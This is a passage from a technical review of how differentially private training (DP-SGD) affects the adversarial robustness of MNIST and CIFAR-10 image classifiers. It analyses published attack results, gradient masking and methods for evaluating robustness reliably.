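The comparison between private and ordinary networks can even reverse with the size of the attack. At size 1, the attack succeeded 11 points more often against LeNet trained with σ = 1.3 and C = 1 than against LeNet trained with SGD, but at size 2 it succeeded 3.7 points less often. The private network seems to have more images very close to a wrong answer and also somewhat more far from one. Studies that each measured only one of these sizes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which network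 is more robust.

For the LeNet with σ = 3 and C = 10, doubling the permitted change from 1 to 2 raised the attack's success rate only from 91.5% to 91.8%. Most images needed only a small change to be misclassified, but the attack failed on about 8% even at the larger limit, either because those images lay far from any decision boundary or because its random walk got stuck.

### CW results

CW does not limit the size of its perturbations, so the next table compares networks by the Euclidean perturbation at which Boenisch and colleagues reached a 100% success rate within 10,000 iterations. A smaller perturbation means the network is easier to fool.

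| σ | C | LeNet | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 1.3 | 3 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 1.3 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Boenisch and colleagues do not state whether these figures are averages over the 1,000 images or the largest change that any image needed. Averages fit the attack results better. If 1.21 were the largest change needed for the ordinary LeNet, every attacked image would have an adversarial example within that distance, but the Boundary Attack failed on a fifth of the images at a perturbation size of 2.

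On LeNet, CW needed a smaller change against every private network than against the SGD network. The smallest was 0.15, for the network with σ = 3 and C = 10. Spread evenly over the image, that changes each pixel by a little more than one of 256 grey levels, compared with about eleven for the SGD network. On the custom architecture, all three private networks with C = 1 needed larger changes than the SGD network. This matches the results from PGD and from the Boundary Attack at size 2, where these networks were also at least as robust as the SGD network.

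### Sorting the results by the amount of noise

Boenisch and colleagues discuss σ and C separately, but with their fixed learning rate and batch size, the product σC determines how much noise each weight receives per step. The table below therefore lists their eight private settings in order of σC. The ordering and the conclusions drawn from it are inferences from their numbers, not their findings.

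| σC | σ | C | Boundary Attack at size 1, LeNet | Boundary Attack at size 1, custom | CW, LeNet | CW, custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 38.5% | 21.6% | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 36.3% | 22.6% | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 40.9% | 26.0% | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| 3.9 | 1.3 | 3 | 41.3% | 26.6% | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 6.5 | 1.3 | 5 | 49.7% | 51.3% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 10 | 57.2% | 86.9% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
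| 20 | 2 | 10 | 65.2% | 98.3% | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 91.5% | 93.6% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Vulnerability almost always rises with σC. The exceptions at low σC are tiny, and the only larger one is at the top of the range, where raising σC from 20 to 30 made the custom network slightly harder to fool by both measures.

This order explains why σ had little effect at C = 1 and a large effect at C = 10. At C = 1, raising σ from 1.3 to 3 raises σC from 1.3 to 3, a range in which neither network changes much. At C = 10, the same increase in σ raises σC from 13 to 30.

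The two settings in the middle of the table are the most informative because they have similar amounts of noise but different privacy guarantees. With σ = 3 and C = 1, the product is 3, and with σ = 1.3 and C = 3, it is 3.9. The first setting gives much stronger privacy because its noise multiplier is more than twice as large. Yet the Boundary Attack's success at size 1 was nearly the same in both settings, at 40.9% and 41.3% on LeNet and 26.0% and 26.6% on the custom network. Vulnerability here followed the amount of noise rather than the strength of the privacy guarantee.

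Sorting the eight settings by C, and then by σ where C is equal, gives the same order as sorting them by σC, so these results cannot show whether the product matters or whether C matters most and σ only adds to its effect. The unreported combinations could help distinguish the two. For example, σ = 3 and C = 3 give σC = 9, while σ = 1.3 and C = 5 give 6.5. A network trained with the first pair should be easier to fool than one trained with the second if the product matters, and harder to fool if C matters most.

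Neither rule seems to be exact. Boenisch and colleagues also trained a custom network with σ = 2 and C = 5 to study gradient masking, and the Boundary Attack fooled it on 95.3% of images at size 1. The attack fooled the network with σ = 1.3 and C = 10 on only 86.9%, even though that network has a higher C and a higher σC (13 rather than 10).

Tursynbek and colleagues provide a rough check by testing their networks on image corruptions that no attacker chose. They used MNIST-C, a copy of the MNIST test set with 31 kinds of corruption, such as blur, rotation and fog. The table gives accuracy on clean images, average accuracy across all 31 kinds of corruption, and the difference between the two.

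| σC | σ | C | Clean accuracy | Average on damaged images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | none | 99.14% | 90.72% | 8.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 97.22% | 77.42% | 19.8 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 96.53% | 74.73% | 21.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 96.34% | 73.52% | 22.8 |
| 1.56 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 96.56% | 73.77% | 22.8 |

The drop again rises with σC, and it is the same for the last two networks, whose values of σ and C differ but have nearly equal products. The range is narrow, though, and the largest step by far is from SGD to the least noisy private network. Most of it comes from a few kinds of damage. Brightening the images reduced the accuracy of the network with σ = 1.3 and C = 1 to 27.62%, while the ordinary network stayed at 96.71%. With JPEG compression, the gap between the two was no wider than on clean images.

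The amount of noise does not explain the differences between architectures. LeNet has 36 times as many weights as the custom network, so at equal σ and C its noise vector is about six times as long. Assuming TensorFlow's default initialization, the noise is also larger relative to the initial weights in LeNet's largest layer. Both differences should raise attack success more on LeNet, but at σ = 1.3 and C = 10 the Boundary Attack's success rate was 30 points above the SGD baseline on LeNet and 68 points above it on the custom network.

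### Clipping without noise

Because the learning rate was fixed, a larger C also allowed longer steps, which might by themselves make a network more vulnerable. The networks with σ = 0 show whether they do, since only the clipping and the step length change among them.

| Raising C from 1 to 10 | Without noise (σ = 0) | With noise (σ = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, LeNet, size 1 | 38.0% to 41.2% | 38.5% to 57.2% |
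| Boundary Attack, LeNet, size 2 | 71.3% to 77.9% | 75.7% to 89.3% |
| Boundary Attack, custom, size 1 | 19.5% to 17.0% | 21.6% to 86.9% |
| Boundary Attack, custom, size 2 | 65.2% to 71.7% | 70.9% to 99.9% |
| CW, LeNet | 1.11 to 1.12 | 1.06 to 0.83 |
| CW, custom | 1.41 to 1.38 | 1.37 to 0.45 |

Increasing the clipping norm C tenfold made every one of these measures clearly worse when training included noise, but made little difference to most of them without noise. The harm from a large C in this study therefore comes almost entirely from the added noise, which scales with C.

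Without noise, the only consistent effect of raising C is at size 2, where attack success rises by about 6.5 points on both architectures. If C were larger than every gradient norm and σ were 0, DP-SGD would clip nothing and would be the same as ordinary SGD, so raising C should move these networks towards the SGD baseline. That baseline is higher at size 2, at 79.4% and 83.2%, which would explain the rise. Tight clipping without noise seems to have made both networks somewhat harder to fool at this size.

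On LeNet at size 1, however, clipping is associated with *more* vulnerability. The attack succeeded on 27.5% of images against SGD, on 38.0% with C = 1 and no noise, and on 41.2% with C = 10 and no noise. For the four private LeNets with the least noise (σC from 1.3 to 3.9), the success rate was between 36.3% and 41.3%, about the same as for the two clipped models without noise. By this measure, the whole difference between the ordinary LeNet and a lightly noised private one already appears with clipping alone.

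The reason is unclear. A clipping norm of 10 should leave most gradients unchanged, so the result should be close to the SGD figure. Either a few very long gradients, from images that the network gets badly wrong, have a disproportionate effect, or the SGD network happened to be unusually robust in this one run. CW shows the same pattern more mildly, with 1.21 for SGD, about 1.11 with clipping but no noise, and 1.01 to 1.06 for those four private networks. Under CW, clipping and light noise each account for part of the drop.

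These results differ from those of Tursynbek and colleagues, who found that a smaller clipping norm lowered robustness, because their test used the same amount of noise in every run. Lowering C therefore weakened the signal relative to the noise, which cannot happen at σ = 0. Their test also shows that σC cannot fully explain robustness, since robustness changed while the noise stayed the same, and that the strength of the signal also matters.

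### How much weight the numbers can bear

Each test used 1,000 images, so the 95% margin of sampling error is about ±3 percentage points for success rates near 50% and ±2 for rates near 90%. For the difference between two networks, it can reach about ±4 points. The rise from 38.5% to 57.2% on LeNet is far larger than this margin. The differences among the LeNets with C = 1 are mostly within it, as is the 2.5-point gap at size 1 between the ordinary custom network and the private one with σ = 1.3 and C = 1.

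Those margins cover only the choice of images. Training is also random, since the starting weights, batches and noise vary from run to run. Neither paper mentions repeating a run, so each figure in the tables describes a single trained network. Results probably vary most between runs where the noise is strongest, which may be why the custom network looks slightly more robust at σC = 30 than at 20.

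Boenisch and colleagues also report no accuracies on unmodified images, so readers can't tell whether the networks at σC = 20 or 30 were accurate enough to use. Tursynbek and colleagues' private networks all kept accuracies above 96% on unmodified images, but their σC was 1.56 or less. Attacking only correctly classified images does not make a poor classifier comparable to a good one, because a network that barely learned the task may get many images right by a narrow margin, and a small change is then enough to make it misclassify them.

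MNIST is also an unusually easy dataset, with large, centred digits on a plain background. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) found that a privately trained network's robustness on MNIST depends heavily on how much of the image the digit fills. Xu and Chen trained LeNet with ε = 3 and a small clipping norm of 0.1, and attacked it with PGD at γ = 4/255, or about 0.016. On normal images, the attack lowered its accuracy only from 97% to 95%. They then made the digits smaller by adding a border around each image and shrinking the result to the original size. At a padding ratio of 50%, accuracy was 95% without the attack and 50% with it. At 75%, the corresponding figures were 86% and 1%.

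Xu and Chen attribute the decline to the smaller digit's weaker signal relative to the privacy noise. But their table does not include an ordinary network, which might also be easier to fool when the digit covers few pixels and the attacker may change every pixel in the image.

The fixed learning rate limits how far the results for large C apply in practice. An engineer who chose C = 10 would normally lower the learning rate to compensate, but neither study tried this. Bu and Zhang, who tuned C and the learning rate together, suggest that a poor choice of these settings may explain why the private networks in both studies were so easy to fool.

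## Why some private models only look robust

Two MNIST results do not fit the pattern that more noise makes a network easier to fool. In Tursynbek and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under strong FGSM attacks leveled off when C was 3 or more, and it leveled off at higher values as C grew. In Boenisch and colleagues' experiments, PGD's success rate on the custom networks with σ = 2 or 3 and C = 10 stopped rising after only about ten steps at γ = 0.3 and stayed below 100%. Yet the Boundary Attack, with perturbations of Euclidean size 1, fooled these two networks more often than any other network in the main experiments.

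Tursynbek and colleagues treated the plateau as real robustness. A larger C means more noise, and they suggested that the noise might lead training to a more robust solution. They cited earlier work in which noisy gradients helped networks learn, because noise can push the weights out of saddle points and poor local minima. But that work was about learning in very deep networks, and theirs had only a few layers. FGSM was also the only attack they ran on the networks with large C. Boenisch and colleagues think it more likely that the networks' gradients were useless to the attacker.

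A flat curve is suspicious even without inspecting the network. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a maximum-norm change of 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey square. A network gives every such square the same label, which is wrong for about nine digits in ten. A perfect attack at γ = 0.5 would therefore succeed at least about 90% of the time against any MNIST network. If the curve stays flat below that level, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. There is no such guarantee at smaller γ, so other evidence is needed to show that the attack failed.

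### Gradient masking and its three kinds

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients. With attacks designed to get around the masking, the three researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They distinguish three ways in which gradients become useless:

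- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the network contains a step with no derivative or because rounding errors corrupt the calculation.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one calculation to the next, because the defence uses random numbers when it classifies an image.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to guide an attack, usually because the computation has very many layers.

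DP-SGD adds noise only during training, so a private network's gradients are not stochastic afterwards. Boenisch and colleagues' measurements suggest vanishing and exploding gradients, possibly with rounding errors, even though their networks are shallow. The masking is a side effect of training, not a deliberate defense, and other methods can produce it too. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes work in which TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, masked gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and values of its weighting parameter.

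### How a gradient can vanish next to an adversarial example

FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The network first turns its raw scores Zᵢ into probabilities pᵢ = e^(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ), and the loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its input gradient as

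∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓZ_y + Σ_(i≠y) pᵢ · ∇ₓZᵢ.

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so both parts of the gradient nearly vanish. Rounding can remove what remains. In single-precision arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 if the correct class's score leads each of the nine others by about 19. The first part is then zero, and the attack no longer pushes the correct score down. At a lead of about 104, the other probabilities round to 0 too, so the whole gradient is zero.

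A network can withstand a gradient-based attack without being robust. Multiplying all its raw scores by 100 changes none of its answers, so every adversarial example still works, but the gradient may vanish. Croce and Hein demonstrate this on a published CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.3% of unmodified images correctly. An improved version of PGD lowered its accuracy only to 79.7% when it used the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.2% when it used a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

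Noisy training could plausibly produce such large scores. Boenisch and colleagues cite an earlier finding that private training can make the values inside a network grow very large when its neurons use ReLU, a function that keeps positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. The custom network has four layers of weights, so doubling every weight would multiply its scores by 16, ignoring the constants that each layer adds.

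ReLU can also block gradients directly because it is flat for negative inputs. A neuron with a negative input passes no gradient back, even if a slightly larger change to the image would activate it and change the model's prediction.

Zero gradients would account for both plateaus. Standard software sets sign(0) to 0, so if the whole input gradient is zero, FGSM returns the original image, however large γ is. Accuracy under FGSM therefore cannot fall below the share of images that have an all-zero gradient and that the network classifies correctly. If a larger C increases that share, the plateau rises, as Tursynbek and colleagues observed. Further PGD steps likewise change nothing once the attack reaches a point where the gradient is zero. This explanation is an inference, since neither study counted the images with an all-zero input gradient.

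Exploding gradients affect PGD less directly. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it takes the same step whether a component is 10 or 200. But where the loss is very steep, the gradient may change direction over a short distance, in which case the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss one step away.

### What the private networks' gradients looked like

Boenisch and colleagues measured the share of gradients that were exactly zero in each layer and the size of the gradients at the first fully connected layer. Private networks had a larger share of zero gradients than ordinary ones. In the custom architecture, that share grew with the clipping norm C.

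The surviving gradients ranged from about −200 to 200 in the private custom networks, compared with about −10 to 10 in networks trained without DP, and their size increased with C. The private custom networks also had more gradients that gave an attacker no direction.

These measurements support the diagnosis but don't prove it. An attack follows the gradient at the input pixels, and Boenisch and colleagues report gradient sizes only for a layer inside the network. The gradient at the input can still be usable when many gradient values inside the network are zero.

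The attack images are more direct evidence. On the ordinary network, the changes PGD made at γ = 0.3 formed patches in particular regions of the digit. These changes looked more like random noise as the networks became more private, as one would expect if the gradients carried little information about the digit's shape.

Boenisch and colleagues' LeNet showed no plateau under PGD. Its gradients also grew with C, but less markedly, and its share of zero gradients hardly differed between privacy settings. The way each architecture shrinks the image between layers may explain the difference. The custom network uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so the gradient flows back to that value alone. Boenisch and colleagues' LeNet uses average pooling, which passes some gradient to each value. Tursynbek and colleagues found their plateau in a LeNet with max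 pooling. The three networks differ in other ways too, so this explanation needs testing. It could account for differences between architectures, but not for why masking appears at large C.

### Three networks with deliberately masked gradients

Boenisch and colleagues next looked for settings that would mask gradients while keeping accuracy "relatively high", though they give no accuracy figures. They report three such networks, all using the custom architecture and σ = 2. The last column gives the Euclidean change with which the CW attack reached 100% success within 20,000 iterations.

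| Network | C | Epochs | Boundary Attack, size 1 | Boundary Attack, size 2 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | 50 | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| m1 | 5 | 50 | 95.3% | 99.7% | 1.34 |
| m2 | 6 | 40 | 80.7% | 95.2% | 1.64 |
| m3 | 7 | 20 | 82.7% | 99.8% | 1.82 |

All three private networks look more robust than the ordinary one when tested only with CW, and m3 looks the most robust. Under the Boundary Attack, however, they are at least four times as easy to fool as the ordinary network at perturbation size 1. Most of their gradients were zero, and the rest were extremely large.

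The amount of noise alone does not determine whether masking occurs. The custom network with σ = 1.3 and C = 10 received more noise per step than m1 (σC = 13 against 10) over the same number of epochs, yet PGD eventually reached 100% success against it. Boenisch and colleagues attribute masking to an unfavourable combination of noise, clipping norm and architecture. Chance may also play a part, since they describe only one network for each setting.

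They diagnosed masking using seven properties that a network with useful gradients should have, drawn from Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues. A "white-box" attack has full access to the network, while a "black-box" attack can only submit inputs and see the results.

| Expected with useful gradients | Result for m1, m2 and m3 |
|---|---|
| Many-step attacks beat one-step attacks | Not reported |
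| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | No: the Boundary Attack did as well as PGD or better |
| Gradient-based attacks beat gradient-free attacks | No: same comparison |
| An attack with no size limit reaches 100% success | Yes: CW did |
| More steps bring more success | No: PGD levelled off |
| A larger γ brings more success | No: PGD levelled off |
| White-box attacks beat transfer attacks from a similar network | Unclear |

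The four failures come from only two observations. The comparison between PGD and the Boundary Attack covers two rows, and PGD's plateau covers the other two. The comparison also mixes norms, since PGD had a limit on each pixel and the Boundary Attack had one on Euclidean distance. If anything, this favours PGD, which at γ = 0.3 could change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 8.4, while the Boundary Attack was effective within a distance of 1.

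Boenisch and colleagues' evidence for the last row is that CW examples transferred much better among these networks than among those in their main transfer experiment. But the examples made on m1, m2 and m3 also contained larger changes, and examples with larger changes tend to transfer better whether or not gradients are masked.

Athalye and colleagues list another sign of masking that is not among the seven: random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks fail. Neither MNIST study reports this test, which is simple to run. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise treating Athalye and colleagues' signs as a sufficient test, because some masked networks do not show them. Carlini and colleagues also call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.

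Cresswell (2025) misreports the figures for m1 in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*. He writes that Boenisch and colleagues found cases in which DP-SGD raised "MIA success rates" from 19% to 95%, and he defines MIA as a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. Boenisch and colleagues ran no such attack. The numbers match the Boundary Attack's success rates at size 1 against the ordinary custom network and m1, so they measure misclassified images rather than leaked training records. They are also an extreme case, since the same attack succeeded on 21.6% of images with σ = 1.3 and C = 1.

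### Why CW also overstated robustness

CW succeeded on every image, so its gradients were not completely useless. The problem is the size of the changes it needed. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), which introduced the Boundary Attack, compared the two attacks on ordinary networks. The Boundary Attack found smaller changes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but CW found smaller ones on MNIST. The median results on MNIST convert to Euclidean distances of about 1.3 for CW and 1.7 for the Boundary Attack, if pixel values span a range of 1.

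On the masked networks the order reversed, and the Boundary Attack found closer adversarial examples than CW. This comparison assumes that CW's figures are averages over the attacked images, which fits the main results best. For m1, the Boundary Attack found an adversarial example within distance 1 on 95.3% of images and within distance 2 on another 4.4%. Even if each remaining image needed a change of 9, about enough to erase a typical digit, the average smallest change would be at most 1.07, compared with 1.34 for CW. The same calculation gives at most 1.53 for m2 and 1.19 for m3, compared with 1.64 and 1.82 for CW. CW therefore missed many of the closest adversarial examples.

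CW's design explains why it could reach 100% success when PGD could not. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner built the attack partly to break defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they traced the apparent protection to very large raw scores. After they shrank the scores and made two other small changes, a standard attack made the model predict their chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images. CW avoids the problem by comparing raw scores directly instead of converting them to probabilities first.

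However, CW still has to follow the gradients of those raw scores. The scores can be flat where neurons have switched off, and a step may jump past the nearest boundary to a more distant one where gradients are huge. Rescaling the scores also changes how CW balances fooling the network against staying close to the original image. CW searches for a constant to restore that balance, but Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradients of its loss too.

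Several of the CW examples for m3 were entirely black because the attack had erased the digit, a change of about 9 for a typical image. A few such failures raise the average considerably. If 5% of images needed a change of 9 and the rest needed 1, the average would be 1.4. Reaching 100% success without a size limit is therefore weak evidence that an attack is working well, and the size of its changes needs to be checked against an attack that does not use gradients.

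### Transfer attacks between private and ordinary networks

A transfer attack is another way to get around masking. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network with useful gradients, then tries them on the target. Boenisch and colleagues did this between custom networks with different privacy settings, using 1,000 images that the network under attack had classified correctly. They ran the test once with CW and once with PGD (γ = 0.3, 40 steps), and report similar results for LeNet.

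Adversarial examples transferred more easily from ordinary networks to private ones than the other way round. Networks with a large clipping norm C were more vulnerable to examples made on other networks, and examples made on them transferred less easily. The networks on which PGD had levelled off seemed to be the most vulnerable to transferred examples, which suggests that they were not robust.

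Boenisch and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the CW version of the transfer test. CW makes the smallest change that fools the substitute, and this change was often smaller on private networks, so examples made on them were less likely to fool another network. PGD with a fixed γ removes much of this difference. Its examples transferred far better than CW's, and the trends stayed the same.

Part of the asymmetry may reflect how fragile the private networks are. If they are easier to fool with almost any change, adversarial examples will transfer to them more readily than from them, regardless of what the two kinds of network have in common. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help separate the two explanations, but Boenisch and colleagues do not report one.

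In their experiments, examples made on private networks with C = 1 or 3 also fooled other private networks more often than examples made on the ordinary network did. Fragile targets cannot explain this difference, because the targets are the same and only the source differs. Private networks seem to share weaknesses that ordinary ones have to a lesser degree. A private network with a small C is therefore a good substitute for attacking one whose own gradients are masked, and an attacker could train it on similar data without seeing the target's weights.

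### How to test a private network

The usual starting point today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for this purpose, on 1,024 images and at several perturbation sizes, and cites its fixed settings, its checks that each attack has converged and the variety of its attacks. That variety is useful against masking:

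- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss adjusts its own step size according to whether the loss is still rising.
- Auto-PGD with the "difference of logits ratio" loss divides the gap between the correct score and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number then changes nothing, so large scores cannot hide the gradient.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. It uses the gradients of the raw scores.
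- Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs the network's scores but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein applied them to 49 published defences without randomness, and for 13 of these, accuracy was more than 10 points lower than the original papers had reported. Used alone, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy up to 89 points higher than the best attack did. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was usually the strongest of the four on MNIST, so a gradient-free attack is especially important for the kind of network that both private-training studies used.

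Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test of robustness, not as proof of it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) documents extreme gradient masking in a network built entirely from differentiable parts, and notes earlier cases in which AutoAttack overstated robustness. *Auto-ART* describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving".

The next step is an adaptive attack, designed for the specific network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes forming a hypothesis about why existing attacks fail, constructing a loss that avoids the problem, choosing a way to minimise it, and repeating the process with what was learned from failed attempts. Given the evidence above, a tester of a DP-SGD network could start by counting zero gradients at the pixels and dividing the raw scores by 10, 100 or 1,000 to see whether PGD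 succeeds more often. If neurons have switched off, Athalye and colleagues' method of approximating derivatives may help. It runs the network normally but replaces a problematic step with a smoother one when calculating the gradient, and it also works on networks that are already differentiable. The tester can then check the result with the Boundary Attack and with adversarial examples transferred from a private network trained with a small C, neither of which uses the target's gradients.

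Testers also need to check their attack software. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks. They score each attack by how close it comes to the best combined result of all the attacks. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They link the difference to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A weak implementation can make an ordinary network look robust, and a tester could mistake this for an effect of private training.

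Cinà and colleagues also favour plotting accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes, because testing at a single size can mislead. They warn, however, that these curves depend on the model's accuracy before the attack.

Gradient measurements help explain why an attack failed, but they do not show how robust a network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Two adversarially trained networks with clearly different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similarly steady gradient directions. The number of steps before the first error distinguished them better. This count can also mislead on a private network, because an attack stuck at a zero gradient takes many steps without causing an error.

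The same standard applies to favourable findings, including Bu and Zhang's result that private networks can be more robust than ordinary ones. In any comparison, the tester should train each setting several times, because the noise differs from run to run and networks with the same privacy budget may differ in whether their gradients are masked.

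## How noisy training makes small input changes more effective

An attack works by raising a wrong class's score above the correct class's score. The size of the change needed depends on the gap between the two scores on the original image and on how quickly that gap closes as the pixels change. Dividing the gap by this rate gives a rough distance from the image to the decision boundary. Training noise can shorten this distance by narrowing the gap or by making the scores more sensitive to the pixels.

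A linear score shows why the sensitivity matters. Suppose the score is the sum of 784 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and training has left independent noise with standard deviation τ in every weight. On an unmodified image, the noise in some weights raises the score and the noise in others lowers it, so most of it cancels. A typical MNIST digit has a Euclidean length of about 9, so the net shift is about 9τ. An attacker who knows the weights can change each pixel so that the noise in every weight shifts the score the same way. The noise in a weight has an average size of about 0.8τ, so changing every pixel by 0.1 moves the score by about 0.1 × 784 × 0.8τ, or 63τ, ignoring the limits on pixel values. This is about seven times the shift that the noise causes on an unmodified image.

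The factor of seven is only an illustration, because real networks are not linear and training on the loss counteracts noise in the weights. But the same imbalance appears in the LeNet experiments of Tursynbek and colleagues, where private training lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and doubled PGD's success rate at γ = 0.1.

### Closer and more curved decision boundaries

Tursynbek and colleagues also estimated the distance to the boundary directly. For a test image with correct class y, they computed for every wrong class k

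|Z_y − Z_k| / ‖∇ₓZ_y − ∇ₓZ_k‖₂,

where Z is a raw score, and kept the smallest result. This is the score gap divided by the speed at which it closes, and it would be the exact Euclidean distance if the scores were linear. For the maximum norm, the sum of the absolute gradient components replaces the Euclidean length in the denominator.

On MNIST, the average distance in the maximum norm fell by 15%, from 0.154 for the ordinary network to 0.131 for the private one with σ = 1.3 and C = 1. In the Euclidean norm, it fell by 16%, from 1.965 to 1.654. On CIFAR-10, both distances fell by about 11%, from 0.268 to 0.238 and from 0.178 to 0.158. The paper lists the larger pair as the maximum-norm distances, but a maximum-norm distance cannot exceed the Euclidean one, so the labels are probably swapped.

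A 15% drop in average distance can double the success rate because the ordinary network's average of 0.154 is not far above the attack's limit of 0.1, so a modest shift can bring many more images within that limit. The averages cover all test images, including those misclassified without an attack, which make up 3.5% for the private network and 0.9% for the ordinary one. Even if every misclassified image counted as a distance of zero, this difference would explain only about two of the 15 points.

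Multiplying every raw score by 100 multiplies both the gap and the gradient by 100, so large scores cannot distort this measure. It is therefore less prone to gradient masking than FGSM or PGD, although inactive neurons can still distort it. The main weakness is that Tursynbek and colleagues report only the ratio, so their figures cannot show whether private training narrowed the gap or steepened the scores. They also measured only one private network per dataset. The MNIST network had the lowest noise level used in the attack experiments on σ and C, and nobody has published the same distances for C = 10. On CIFAR-10, both networks reused convolutional layers pretrained on a related dataset, and DP-SGD trained only the last three layers.

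The distance formula treats the boundary as flat. To see how much it bends, the researchers computed the Hessian of the loss, the matrix H of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels, at 100 test images. A small change β to the image alters the loss by roughly

∇ₓL · β + ½ βᵀHβ,

so a large eigenvalue of H means that the loss rises faster and faster in some direction. On MNIST, the largest eigenvalue was about 100 times greater for the private network. On CIFAR-10 it was also greater, though this was not true of all the ten largest eigenvalues. Tursynbek and colleagues count this as a sign of vulnerability because earlier work had found less curved boundaries in robust networks.

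The hundredfold difference probably exaggerates how much the boundaries differ. In a ReLU network, the raw scores are piecewise linear in the pixels, so nearly all the curvature of the loss comes from converting scores into probabilities. That curvature shrinks as the network becomes more confident. An ordinary MNIST network is usually very confident, so its Hessian would be small even if its boundaries bent as sharply as the private network's.

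### Two groups of inputs

Tursynbek and colleagues explain the change in distances intuitively, suggesting that private training makes each record's influence less visible and so may even out the size of the region around each example in which the prediction stays the same. Measurements on individual images suggest the opposite. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) computed the length of the input gradient for every MNIST test image. Their private network, with ε = 3 and C = 0.1, was 98.1% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary network.

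The distribution of gradient lengths had one peak for the ordinary network and two for the private network. Most images in the private network had much shorter gradients than was typical under ordinary training, but a second group had very long ones, so small changes to those images could raise the loss greatly. The private network's largest Hessian eigenvalues also split into two groups.

Wu and colleagues think clipping is the likely cause. An image that is hard for the network to classify produces a long weight gradient. In ordinary training, such gradients dominate their batch until the network has learned the image. DP-SGD cuts them to length C, so they affect the update no more than the gradients of easier images do, and the network may never fit the hard ones. The loss around similar test images then stays steep. A different clipping rule, which gives hard examples relatively more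 weight, moved the distribution somewhat closer to that of ordinary training, as expected if clipping is the cause.

A split between a group of fragile images and a more robust majority could also explain an odd result in Boenisch and colleagues' experiments. Clipping at C = 1 without noise made LeNet easier to fool with the Boundary Attack at perturbation size 1 but harder to fool at size 2. This connection is an inference, because the two groups of researchers trained different networks and Boenisch and colleagues did not measure input gradients for each image.

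Short input gradients do not prove that the majority is robust, because a confident network has short gradients wherever its boundaries lie. Wu and colleagues therefore also estimated a local Lipschitz constant, which measures how far the values in the network's last hidden layer can move relative to the change in the input:

max over nearby x′ of ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

where h(x) is the vector of those values. A search like PGD looks for the x′ that makes the ratio largest. The constant comes from the layer before the final scores, so confidence does not shrink it.

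They compared all three measures with each image's certified radius, the distance within which a smoothed version of the network provably keeps its answer. Larger values of every measure went with smaller radii, and for private networks the Lipschitz constant predicted the radius best. One of their modified private training methods produced networks with longer input gradients than the others but a lower Lipschitz constant. These networks withstood FGSM best, although gradient length alone would have ranked them as the least robust.

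### Activations that grow during private training

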